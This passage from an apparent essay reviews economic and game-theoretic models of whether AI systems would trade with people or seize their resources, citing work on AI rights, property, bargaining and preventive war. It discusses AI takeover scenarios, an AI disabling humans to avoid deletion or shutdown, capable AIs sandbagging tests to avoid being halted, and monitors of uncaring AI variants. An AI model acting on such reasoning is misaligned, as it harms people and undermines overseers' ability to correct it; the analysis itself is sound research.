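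The AI might even replace people who use the mine better than it can. In the tax example, the town produces 8 units and the AI collects 4. If the AI could produce 6 by itself, replacing the town would reduce total output by 2 but give the AI 2 more. People can't prevent this just by being more productive, because the AI gains only from the part of their output it can collect.

An AI that could collect more would have more reason to keep people. If it forced them to go on producing 8 units and left them 1 to live on, it would get 7, more than the 6 it could make alone. Thompson argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. This incentive would protect them from pointless cruelty, but only while they produced more for the AI than machines could in their place.

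Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage, since the AI's computing power might be worth more in designing spacecraft than in mining zinc. In the extension, this means R is small. If R is below T, the AI has no reason to take over, whatever the value of K.

As in Noah Smith's doctor example, this protects people while computing power is scarce. But it leaves out the ore, land and energy people use. If the AI could get more from those inputs than it collects in tax, R would exceed T. R could also come to exceed T as the AI's machines improved.

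Thompson also argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. This is convincing if the AI has no use for anything that people hold. But an AI with an insatiable goal could have no need for human labour and still want a mine that people own.

An AI that didn't want people's resources could still harm them, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. However, a stronger reason to pay doesn't give people more to offer a self-sufficient AI.

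## Contracts, property and delegation

In Thompson's games, nobody can hold the AI to a promise, but the AI has nothing to fear from people as long as it behaves. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, drop the assumption that good behavior keeps the AI safe. An AI is legally its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. The developer has good reason to do so when the AI's goals differ from its own, because an AI that shares 40% of the developer's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the developer's side. The AI therefore has a reason to disable anyone who might help the developer, possibly all humans.

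### Why both sides attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by making people unable to pursue their goals. Each would try to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that survived could strike back. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

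| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and people face the same choice. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on the assumption that attacking first is better than having to defend. In this game g is zero, because two sides that ignore each other don't trade.

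Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects people to delete it. People could instead grant it a right not to be deleted and make it work for them. Suppose an obedient AI gets t and people get 5,000 − t. The AI obeys only if t is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People must also keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to ignore the AI, and the AI would then do better to attack. Any t between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no t would work, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 2,999. Even when some t works, everything the AI gets comes from people, so they always have a reason to take the right back.

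### Repeated trade

Humans and AIs both gain from contracts with each other. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a sale raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3. Without a court, each side would do best by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return, so neither would risk the sale. A court removes the incentive to cheat by penalizing whoever breaks the contract.

No court could enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner could ignore the court or destroy it. A court could, however, enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. The AI would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it and the right to own property, since otherwise its developer could confiscate whatever it earned.

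Salib and Goldstein combine the two games. In each round, the sides can trade, which gives each 3 units and leads to another round, or one side can attack, which ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

In the dam example, g, the value to the AI of trade with the town, was 25 units a year only because the AI kept its gains. If its developer can take those gains or delete the AI tomorrow, g is close to zero. Rights that protected the AI from this would bring g back towards 25. They would also weaken the motive of Saklakov's AI, which fights only to avoid shutdown.

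The number of rounds settles less than it seems to. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more rounds. But with a discount factor of δ, even endless trade is worth only

3/(1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000, and a 0.1% chance of shutdown in each round is enough to bring δ down that far. If a round lasts a day, a δ of 0.9994 means that the AI discounts the future by about 20% a year, and many AIs might be more patient than that. If a round lasts a year, few would be patient enough.

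In the model, the AI also gains from an attack only once but gains from trade in every round. That makes sense for a stockpile the AI would soon use up, but a dam produces electricity every year. If the seized inputs would earn the AI 4 units a round and trade would earn it 3, trade would never catch up, however patient the AI was. Contracts therefore prevent a seizure mainly when people's work is worth more to the AI, year after year, than what it could make from their inputs.

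Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace isn't certain. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their game has become a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither gives up. Let V be the value of lasting trade and p the probability the AI gives to people choosing trade. Trading is worth pV to the AI, while attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so it trades if

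p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

The AI has to be 99.9% sure that people will cooperate if V is 5,001, 50% sure if V is 6,000, and only 17% sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them safely, because giving up that advantage would be good evidence that people meant to cooperate.

In this model, the AI can't gain by trading first and attacking later, because an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks. A real AI could keep its earnings and then attack, and people might not trust one that was growing stronger.

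### AIs that need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein accept that contracts fail if the AI can win a war with almost no losses and has nothing to gain from people, and they write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful.

People can sell each piece of their land and energy to an AI only once, and after that they have only their labour to offer. As in Noah Smith's argument, an AI that is short of chips might still hire them, but an AI that is short of the energy people need to live would not. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

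A very capable AI may still compete with people for resources, despite the hope that greater ability would solve this problem. It might build fusion reactors, which would make chips scarce again instead of energy. But an AI that can build reactors can probably build chip factories too. If its goal is insatiable, it will keep adding chips until energy, land or some other input runs short, and people may need that input as well.

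Rights could also make a later war worse. An AI with wages and a bank account could save money, buy weapons or improve itself until people were no longer a threat to it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how the AI uses its computing power. Fines could help enforce these duties because the AI would have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if war broke out, which would hurt the AI more than people. The fines and the chip system would raise c, but only while the AI could not evade them.

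### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that people might be safe even if they did no work and lived entirely on rents and dividends, provided that AIs owned property under the same laws. If AIs took everything people had, each AI would have reason to fear that it would be next. Even an AI that felt safe would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less.

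Assadi compares people to the residents of Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main deterrent is the damage this would do to everyone's confidence in property.

This argument raises c, since the AI now risks part of its own wealth when it takes someone else's. How much it raises c depends on how much each side owns. If AIs owned 99% of all property, taking the remaining 1% from people would make them about 1% richer, so they would do better to leave it alone if they expected the seizure to lose them more than about 1% of their wealth through theft or slower growth. If people owned half of everything, the AIs could double their wealth by taking it, so they would hold back only if they expected to lose more than half of the new total. The argument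 is therefore weakest early on, when people still own most things. It becomes stronger later, unless the AIs care less about what happens to such minor owners.

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and banned private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Civil war and the damage from the First World War must account for some of these declines. The Bolsheviks also threatened almost every owner in the country, including the peasants who fed it. The collapse is good evidence against abolishing property in general, but much weaker evidence against robbing a small group that produces nothing.

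### A rule that excludes only humans

Assadi accepts that AIs might replace the present system with another one. The argument clearly fails if one AI becomes so dominant that it needs no others, because there would be nobody left to frighten. Assadi thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%.

AIs might also coordinate so well that they could keep property among themselves and exclude anyone who couldn't coordinate as well. Assadi replies that even very capable agents hide information from one another and struggle to commit to promises. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Assadi adds that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stall. This comparison is less reassuring because the seller has the protection of courts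 and police that Amazon doesn't control.

But AIs might be able to dispossess people without a complicated treaty, using only a simple rule that each AI expected the others to follow. In the interview, Filan suggests a rule that excludes everyone who no longer produces anything. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs would expect to become obsolete too and would want to live on their savings. If the stronger AIs adopted such a rule, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, and the stronger AIs could lose more than they gained from people's property.

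This is a good reply to a rule against the unproductive, but not to a rule against humans. An AI that becomes obsolete doesn't become human, so it can support a rule against humans without risking its own savings. Assadi questions why AIs would divide the world that way when they could form alliances that included people. Denying AIs all rights would make the division more obvious, as slavery gave slaves a common enemy, and granting them rights would make it less so. People who uploaded their minds to computers would blur it further. Financial ties might help more. If AIs held shares in the same companies as people, or had lent people money, a seizure that disrupted those companies or bankrupted the borrowers would hurt AIs too.

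Filan also objects that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas the other 49 states couldn't turn Alaska into more copies of their own citizens. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, and that the economy would still need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs. Filan's point makes the weaker AIs' fear of being next more realistic, which supports Assadi's argument, but it also gives the strongest AIs less reason to care what the weaker ones think.

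AIs would not all have to agree to break the rules. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing something from people. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is 39%, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AIs would police one another.

### Owners who lost their property while others kept theirs

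There is some historical support for the fear of being next. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it extended this discrimination further than he had expected, to Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

But governments have robbed one group for a long time without making the rest feel unsafe. The United States had treaties with the Cherokee, who had taken up the farming methods it encouraged. Under President Andrew Jackson, it took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the government's point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars against them became more costly.

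That explanation fits the other tribes, but white settlers did not conclude that their own farms were next. Distrust spread among those who resembled the victims. If AIs dispossessed all humans at once, no similar group would remain to distrust them. The AIs would face consequences like those Assadi describes only if they dispossessed people one country at a time, or if some AIs saw themselves as being in the humans' position.

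Salib and Goldstein mention two other cases. In Portugal, the Inquisition imprisoned merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't recover it and became reluctant to trade with anyone in Portugal. This supports Assadi, because the damage reached people who weren't targets. However, the Inquisition got the assets and used them to find more victims, while traders bore much of the damage. In the second case, King Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290. Salib and Goldstein say that debts between him and the Jews were coming due at the time. The expulsion didn't destroy other English landowners' hold on their estates.

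An AI may therefore seize property even when the damage to the economy exceeds its gain, as long as others bear most of the damage. The fear of being next restrains it only to the extent that it would itself suffer.

Assadi argues that total expropriation has been rare, and that the clearest case in which it may have been rational is Tasmania, where the colonists were far more advanced than the native people and had never shared a legal system with them. Assadi therefore wants AIs to join the human property system early, before the gap becomes so wide. But an AI within that system could still take most of what people own and leave the rest secure. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to pressure Native American tribes into giving up most of their land in exchange for ploughs and training, a policy that Assadi told AXRP was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Even with property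 rights, Assadi guesses that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10%, and perhaps twice that without them.

### An AI with its own control problem

Thompson assumed that an AI never loses control of other AIs it sends to do a job. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes the opposite and argues that an AI might refrain from seizing power because doing so would require it to create something it couldn't control. The main assumptions are already in the 2017 version of the paper.

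Gans starts with an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. People differ in strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. An AI that makes paperclips starts at 0 and must spend k(y) in resources to reach strength y. It can then take F(y), which is everything owned by people weaker than y. The AI chooses y to maximise

F(y) − k(y).

The AI keeps growing stronger as long as the next person's property is worth more than the resources it needs to overpower that person. Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly, and reaching power y takes k(y) = 40y² units. The AI goes to y = 1, takes all 100 units and has 60 left after using 40 to gain power. If k(y) = 80y², it stops at y = 0.625, where it takes 62.5 units and has 31.25 left. Taking everything would leave it with only 20. The AI must also be able to rob the weakest people without using any resources,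 because it starts with nothing.

So far, the AI can increase its strength directly, and the comparison is again between v and c. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, because specialists learn faster than generalists, and that to gain power it needs one whose goal is power.

An agent that switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

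- The new AI's interests differ from those of its creator.
- The new AI wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold between them.
- The new AI is stronger than its creator.

A power-seeking AI would meet all three conditions. It would use everything it could get, including the paperclip maker's wire and machines, to gain more power. The paperclip maker foresees that this would leave it with no paperclips, so it never switches the power-seeking AI on.

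The AI does switch on other AIs that do research, such as how to make paperclips from wood. A research AI has no power to take anything from its creator, and it has the same reason as its creator not to build a power-seeking AI. In the dam example, Gans's argument implies a higher c, because an AI that tried to take the town's electricity would also lose its own. The research raises v by making more of what people own useful to the AI.

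Gans concludes that the AI will get resources only through voluntary trade, so people "cannot be made worse off" by it. That doesn't follow, because voluntary trade can harm people who aren't part of it. When the AI outbid the town for electricity, it traded voluntarily with the dam's owner, and tenants still lost their power.

### Doing the job itself

If the AI can gain power without creating a separate AI, the control problem disappears and the earlier result holds again. The AI takes everything, provided each increase in strength gains it more than the AI spends on that increase. Gans acknowledges this and leaves open whether an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goal.

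Some kinds of seizure may not require the AI to create anything stronger than itself. For example, an AI that can already write convincing messages could send forged instructions to the dam's operators. In Gans's argument, c rises only for seizures that the AI is too weak to carry out alone.

Reliable copying also removes the problem. A person can't write down everything they value as a program, but an AI might copy its own software without describing its goal. An exact copy of the AI that calculates pi wants the same digits and doesn't care which machine produces them, so the first of Gans's conditions fails. A thousand copies could together overpower people who could resist a single copy. Gans's model excludes this possibility because it doesn't allow coalitions. An AI that wanted resources for itself, rather than more digits or paperclips, would still have to worry that its copies would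 become rivals.

However, copies are no more capable than the original. An AI that needs a more capable helper has to change something, which might alter the goal. Gans considers a helper whose only goal is to gather resources for its creator. The helper might never be sure it had gathered enough, so it might refuse to switch itself off and keep using resources that the creator wanted for paperclips. People face the same problem when they specify an AI's goal, and an AI would not necessarily find it easier.

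But the AI doesn't have to be certain that its helper will stay loyal. Switching the helper on is a gamble like seizing the dam, which was worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 81%. If success would bring a thousand times what the AI makes in peace, a chance of loyalty above 0.1% is enough. Gans effectively sets the chance at zero. An AI that values every unit equally would accept a very unreliable helper for a large enough gain, while one whose goal levels off would be much more careful.

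Gans's model also contains only one paperclip maker. If that AI expected a rival or a reckless company to release a power-seeking AI, it would have to weigh the danger from that AI against the danger from its own helper. It might lose everything even if it created nothing, so creating a fairly unreliable helper could be the better choice.

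## Bargaining models of dependence and leverage

An AI and a town that both gain by dealing with each other still have to settle how to divide the gain. The town can end up worse off than before the AI arrived, even if it freely accepts the deal and nobody fights. Whether it does depends on what would happen to each side if they failed to agree.

### What a bargain guarantees

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. Each has a disagreement point, which is what that person ends up with if they don't agree. Nash looked for a rule that picks one agreement and meets a few conditions:

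- No other possible agreement is better for both sides.
- If the two sides lose some options they would not have chosen anyway, they still make the same choice.
- Two sides in identical positions gain equally.
- The units in which each side measures its utility make no difference.

The only rule that meets all of these picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured from that side's disagreement point. If the sides can pay each other in money, they split the total gain equally.

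Suppose the town can make 40 units a year alone, as it did before the AI came, and the AI can make 20 alone. Together they can make 100. Cooperation adds 40 units, so each side gains 20, and the town ends up with 60.

Nash assumed in 1950 that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the sides can threaten each other. Suppose that if talks fail, the AI takes or buys up the town's electricity, leaving the town with 10 units and the AI with 50. Cooperation still adds 40 units and each side still gains 20, but the town now ends up with only 30. The town accepts because 30 is better than 10, although it had 40 before the AI came.

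The result therefore depends on choosing the right disagreement point. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two sides who take turns making offers. In one version they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. Both versions lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is very slight, but only with the proper disagreement point. The choice matters because a town might live well while talks drag on but badly once they collapse.

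### Mohseni's model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to examine the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. Biologists call a relationship mutualistic if each side does better than it would without the other. Mohseni applies this test to humans and asks when an agreement with an AI leaves them better off than they were before AI.

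The two sides divide one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Humans' share of the resources (the AI gets 1 − x) |
| κ | Capability: what the AI could make with all the resources at full productivity |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without human cooperation |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| xₕ | The share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI |
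| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if talks fail |
| γ | What the AI loses if talks fail, as a fraction of κ |
| α | Care: the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |

The AI makes κ(1 − x) if humans get at least x̄, and only θ times as much if they get less. Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources in human hands 10 times as productive, s is 10 and humans reach 0.63 again with a tenth of the resources. So xₕ = 0.1.

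An indifferent AI has α = 0 and gives humans resources only to pay for what they supply. If it gives them a share x of at least x̄, it makes κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and works without them, it makes κθ. The deal is better for the AI only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

Humans are better off than before only if x is above xₕ. A share that suits both sides therefore exists if and only if

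θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

With xₕ = 0.1 and a smaller x̄, exchange can be enough only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.9. At θ = 0.92, the AI would give humans at most 8% of the resources, leaving them with 87% of their old welfare.

Capability (κ) doesn't affect how much the AI would give humans, because it multiplies what the AI makes with them and what it makes without them by the same factor. At θ = 0.6, an AI with κ = 1 makes 0.7 if it gives humans 30% of the resources and 0.6 if it works alone. With κ = 1,000, it makes 700 with humans and 600 alone. Both AIs would be willing to give humans as much as 40% of the resources.

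In the repair example, the AI makes 2,000 designs if the engineers do its repairs and 1,600 if it does them itself, so θ is 0.8 and it would give the engineers at most a fifth of its output. Comparative advantage guarantees only that θ is below 1. For people to be as well off as before, 1 − θ must be larger than the share they need.

### What humans can threaten

Humans may also be able to hurt an AI that refuses to deal with them. If it would lose γκ in the conflict, it accepts any share of at least x̄ that satisfies

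x < 1 − θ + γ.

Multiplying by κ gives the same comparison of v − c with g as before. What humans hold is worth κx to the AI, the AI would lose κγ in the conflict, and human cooperation is worth κ(1 − θ) to it.

This second source of leverage can protect humans even when θ is 1, provided γ is larger than xₕ. But Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI improves. Suppose people could destroy 20 units of output. That is 20% of what an AI with κ = 100 can make, which is enough to secure a share of 0.1. With κ = 1,000, it is only 2%, which is too little.

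However, some kinds of damage grow with the AI's output. If people could cut off half of an AI's electricity for a year, it would lose half of that year's output, no matter how much it could produce per megawatt. So γ need not fall as the AI becomes more productive, but it would fall if the AI learned to guard or replace its power lines.

A relationship that rests only on threats isn't mutualism by Mohseni's definition, because the AI would do better if humans didn't exist. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep looking for ways to disarm them.

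### Who gets the gain

Even when some share would suit both sides, humans may not get it. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's rule that picks the share with the largest value of

(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p.

Here p is the AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. It covers advantages that the disagreement points leave out, such as patience and speed.

The table applies this rule to an indifferent AI with θ = 0.5. Humans need a share of 0.1 to be as well off as before and 0.05 to keep working, and they would lose half their old welfare if talks failed.

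| AI's bargaining power | Humans' share | Human welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 132% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 85% |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 62% |

In the last row, the AI gives humans just enough to keep them working. It would give them the same amount even if θ were zero and it could produce nothing without them. Being indispensable protects people's ability to work, but not necessarily anything else.

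Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. The exchange condition held in 62% of them, but an agreement with an indifferent AI left both sides better off than they would be without each other in only 37%. The difference comes from bargaining power. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. On one illustrative path, where both bargaining power and independence rise, humans fall below their old welfare when θ is only about 0.34.

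Competition between suppliers has a similar effect. When one town bargained with the AI, it got 30 units, and would have had 10 if talks had failed. Suppose a second, identical town can supply the same repairs. If one town asks for 30, the other can offer 29, and they keep undercutting each other until both ask for 10. This happens however badly the AI needs the repairs. The towns could avoid it by bargaining together, as long as neither made a separate deal.

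If several AIs want the same workers, they bid up the human share of the resources until the winner gains nothing by hiring them, which happens at 1 − θ. At θ = 0.95, that share is only 5%, however many AIs are bidding. Copies of one model might not bid against one another at all.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In an example from Mohseni, an elite of 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. The elite stays better off than before until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. At θ = 0.5, everyone else needs the AI's care to be 0.81 to stay better off than before. The gap comes from the assumption that they have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. When Mohseni gives them the same parameter values as the elite, they need no care at θ = 0.5. But the assumption is reasonable if people outside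 the elite are easy to replace. They might then depend on the elite to share what it gets from the AI.

### How much the AI must care

Now suppose the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it. Giving them the share xₕ loses the AI κxₕ of output and restores human welfare to 0.63. An AI that cares about human welfare is willing to do this only if

α × 0.63 ≥ (1 − α) × κxₕ,

which means

α ≥ κxₕ / (κxₕ + 0.63).

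With xₕ = 0.1, the AI's care must be at least 0.94 when κ = 100 and at least 0.994 when κ = 1,000. These lower bounds hold however bargaining power is divided, but if the AI has nearly all of it, the requirement at κ = 100 is slightly higher, about 0.96.

Mohseni points out that a number like 0.94 depends on the units for output and welfare. In concrete terms, the AI has to value restoring people's old standard of living as much as 10 units of its own output, which is a tenth of everything it could make. This is a lot to expect of an AI that cares only slightly about people, but it sounds much less demanding than near-perfect alignment with human goals.

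The required care approaches 1 only if extra resources become more and more valuable to the AI, compared with human welfare, as its capability grows. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, but it assumes more than insatiability. An AI that judges its success by the fraction of its greatest possible output that it achieves is also insatiable, because it wants every megawatt it can get, yet the required care is about 0.14 at any capability. When Mohseni solved the model with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability, no combination of parameter values required care of 0.9 or more.

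One objection to Mohseni is that growth will make humans easy to support. Mohseni accepts that this lowers the required care, but replies that it gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them. The reply is correct. For an AI that does care, the formula shows which kind of growth lowers the care required. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's, κxₕ stays the same and so does the required care. If the AI acquires a thousand times more resources in space, κ is a thousand times larger and xₕ a thousand times smaller, so κxₕ doesn't change either. The required care falls only if people get better at living on few resources faster than the AI gets better at using resources. Mohseni doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy.

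An AI with a bounded goal could satisfy people's material needs easily, but people may also want to be able to correct it. Let c be the weight they put on this control, and ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI. If the AI's goal is worth at most 1 to it and is nearly achieved, humans with little bargaining power end up better off than before only if its care is at least about

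ρ / (ρ + c).

With c = 0.25, this is 0.29 if ρ is 0.1 and 0.67 if ρ is 0.5. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to allow the correction. This result assumes that no increase in wealth could make up for losing all control, which many people might dispute.

Training might also make an AI care about something slightly different from human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. In Mohseni's model, if a measure reflects only half of any change in welfare, an AI with a care of 0.94 for that measure behaves like one with a care of 0.89 for welfare itself. That would be too little in the example above.

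### Care among competing AIs

An AI that leaves resources to humans has fewer for itself. Mohseni considers what happens if AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves humans a share xₐ, while an uncaring one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch the uncaring variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. It spreads if

σq < xₐ.

Suppose caring AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans and uncaring AIs leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 10% of the resources of each one they catch, the expected loss is 5%. That is less than caring AIs give up, so the uncaring AIs spread. If the monitors take 30% instead, the expected loss is 15% and the uncaring AIs die out.

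This changes if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, because uncaring monitors don't report anyone. With a fine of 30%, uncaring AIs die out if they make up less than a third of the population, but take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

The same formula gives some reason for optimism. If caring AIs leave humans only a millionth of all resources, an uncaring AI gains very little by leaving nothing, and an expected fine slightly above that share is enough to stop it from spreading. Developers can also impose the loss by retiring a model, and customers can do so by no longer using it. Selection for AIs that keep more for themselves is a danger mainly if nobody is choosing which AIs to copy, or if those who choose care only about output.

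Humans' share of resources can still fall when several AIs care about them. Each AI would rather that another supported humans, so those that care most give up resources first and grow more slowly. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with some resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to xₕ or lower. One generous AI isn't enough to prevent this, because its share of all resources keeps shrinking.

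People's ability to punish AIs may decline as well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that the penalty people can impose on an AI's reproduction is proportional to how independent they are of AI. A town that can't run its hospital without an AI, for example, can hardly threaten to switch it off. In the model, independent people have fewer children but are protected when AI systems fail. Natural selection balances these two effects and may leave people with less independence than they need to control AI. Over a few decades, convenience would probably reduce independence more than differences in birth rates would.

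### Promises a growing AI can't keep

So far, each side's position has stayed fixed during the bargain. If the AI is becoming more powerful, it may offer humans good terms today and demand better ones for itself tomorrow. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon described this problem between states. A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

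Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units of output a year. A war would permanently cut output by a fifth, and the winner would get the rest. The AI would have a 10% chance of winning a war this year and a 50% chance from next year on.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units a year. If they wait, they can get at most the full 100 units this year. From next year, the AI could expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 units a year from a war, so it won't accept less than 40, and humans can keep at most 60. They do better by fighting now if their discount factor is above 0.7.

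Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave humans 80 units a year and the AI 20. If they fought this year, the AI would get only 8 units a year on average. But next year the AI will be able to get 40, and nobody can make it keep a promise to accept 20. The deal can therefore fail even if neither side is mistaken or dishonest about its present intentions.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for such a breakdown. The most the weaker side can credibly offer is everything today, plus whatever it could not secure for itself by fighting later. If this is less than the stronger side could get by fighting today, no acceptable deal exists. For very patient sides whose balance of power shifts once, this happens when

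(rise in the AI's chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d,

where d is the fraction of output that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is greater than 0.2. If war destroyed 40% instead, the left side would be 0.24 and peace would be possible.

Whether humans fight also depends on the speed of the shift. With a discount factor of 0.9, they fight if the AI's chance of winning rises from 10% to 50% in one year, but not if it rises by four percentage points a year for ten years. The gradual shift avoids a war, but humans still end up with 60 units, the same loss that would have led them to fight if it had happened in one year.

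Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI to cause unusually fast shifts in power, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AIs may improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI that agreed to let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would be weaker if they let the AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities to reduce the shift in power.

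The threat of preventive war applies only while people could plausibly win. Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a very unequal fight, as when a person steps on an anthill.

In Mohseni's version, people can halt the development of more independent AI instead of going to war. They halt it if they expect a worse deal later, even when a binding promise would leave both sides better off. Moderate care by the AI can make these wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's example, people halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI has no care, and in 86% if its care is 0.8. The more caring AI already gives humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose if it later gains bargaining power. Wasteful halts disappear only when the AI's care is above about 0.995.

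People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Mohseni shows that when highly capable AIs lose little by hiding their abilities and are not too common, all of them hide, even those that care about humans. People then couldn't infer anything about an AI's goals from catching it hiding. Mohseni therefore recommends that people not base the decision to halt on capability alone, and that they make binding arrangements while they can still halt the AI. An arrangement made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, though the AI might be clever enough to escape an earlier one.

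### How soon AI could do without people

Mohseni assumes that independence will rise but doesn't prove it. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, θ might never get close to 1.

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR describes what AIs would need to do to be fully independent of humans. If every human died, AIs would have to maintain their power plants and chips and keep making more copies of themselves, which includes mining quartz, manufacturing chips and building data centres. Cotra says AIs clearly can't do this today, but thinks it more likely than not that they will be able to within ten years.

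In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI stops needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra disagree mainly about physical work. Lee points to small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. He adds that robots break down and that much of what chip factory workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on that knowledge, and that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware.

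Lee's examples are good evidence that the last few physical tasks could take a long time to automate, but humans may lose their leverage well before the AI can do everything. In the example with xₕ = 0.1, exchange fails at θ = 0.9, and an AI with strong bargaining power can push humans below their old welfare much earlier.

Lee also accepts that, a decade or more before full independence, an AI could in theory run a society by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do, but thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Such an AI would depend heavily on human bodies, but it could easily replace any particular worker. Unless the workers refused together, competition could push their pay down to what they would get without a deal, and a low θ would then protect them very little.

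### Left alone or protected by law

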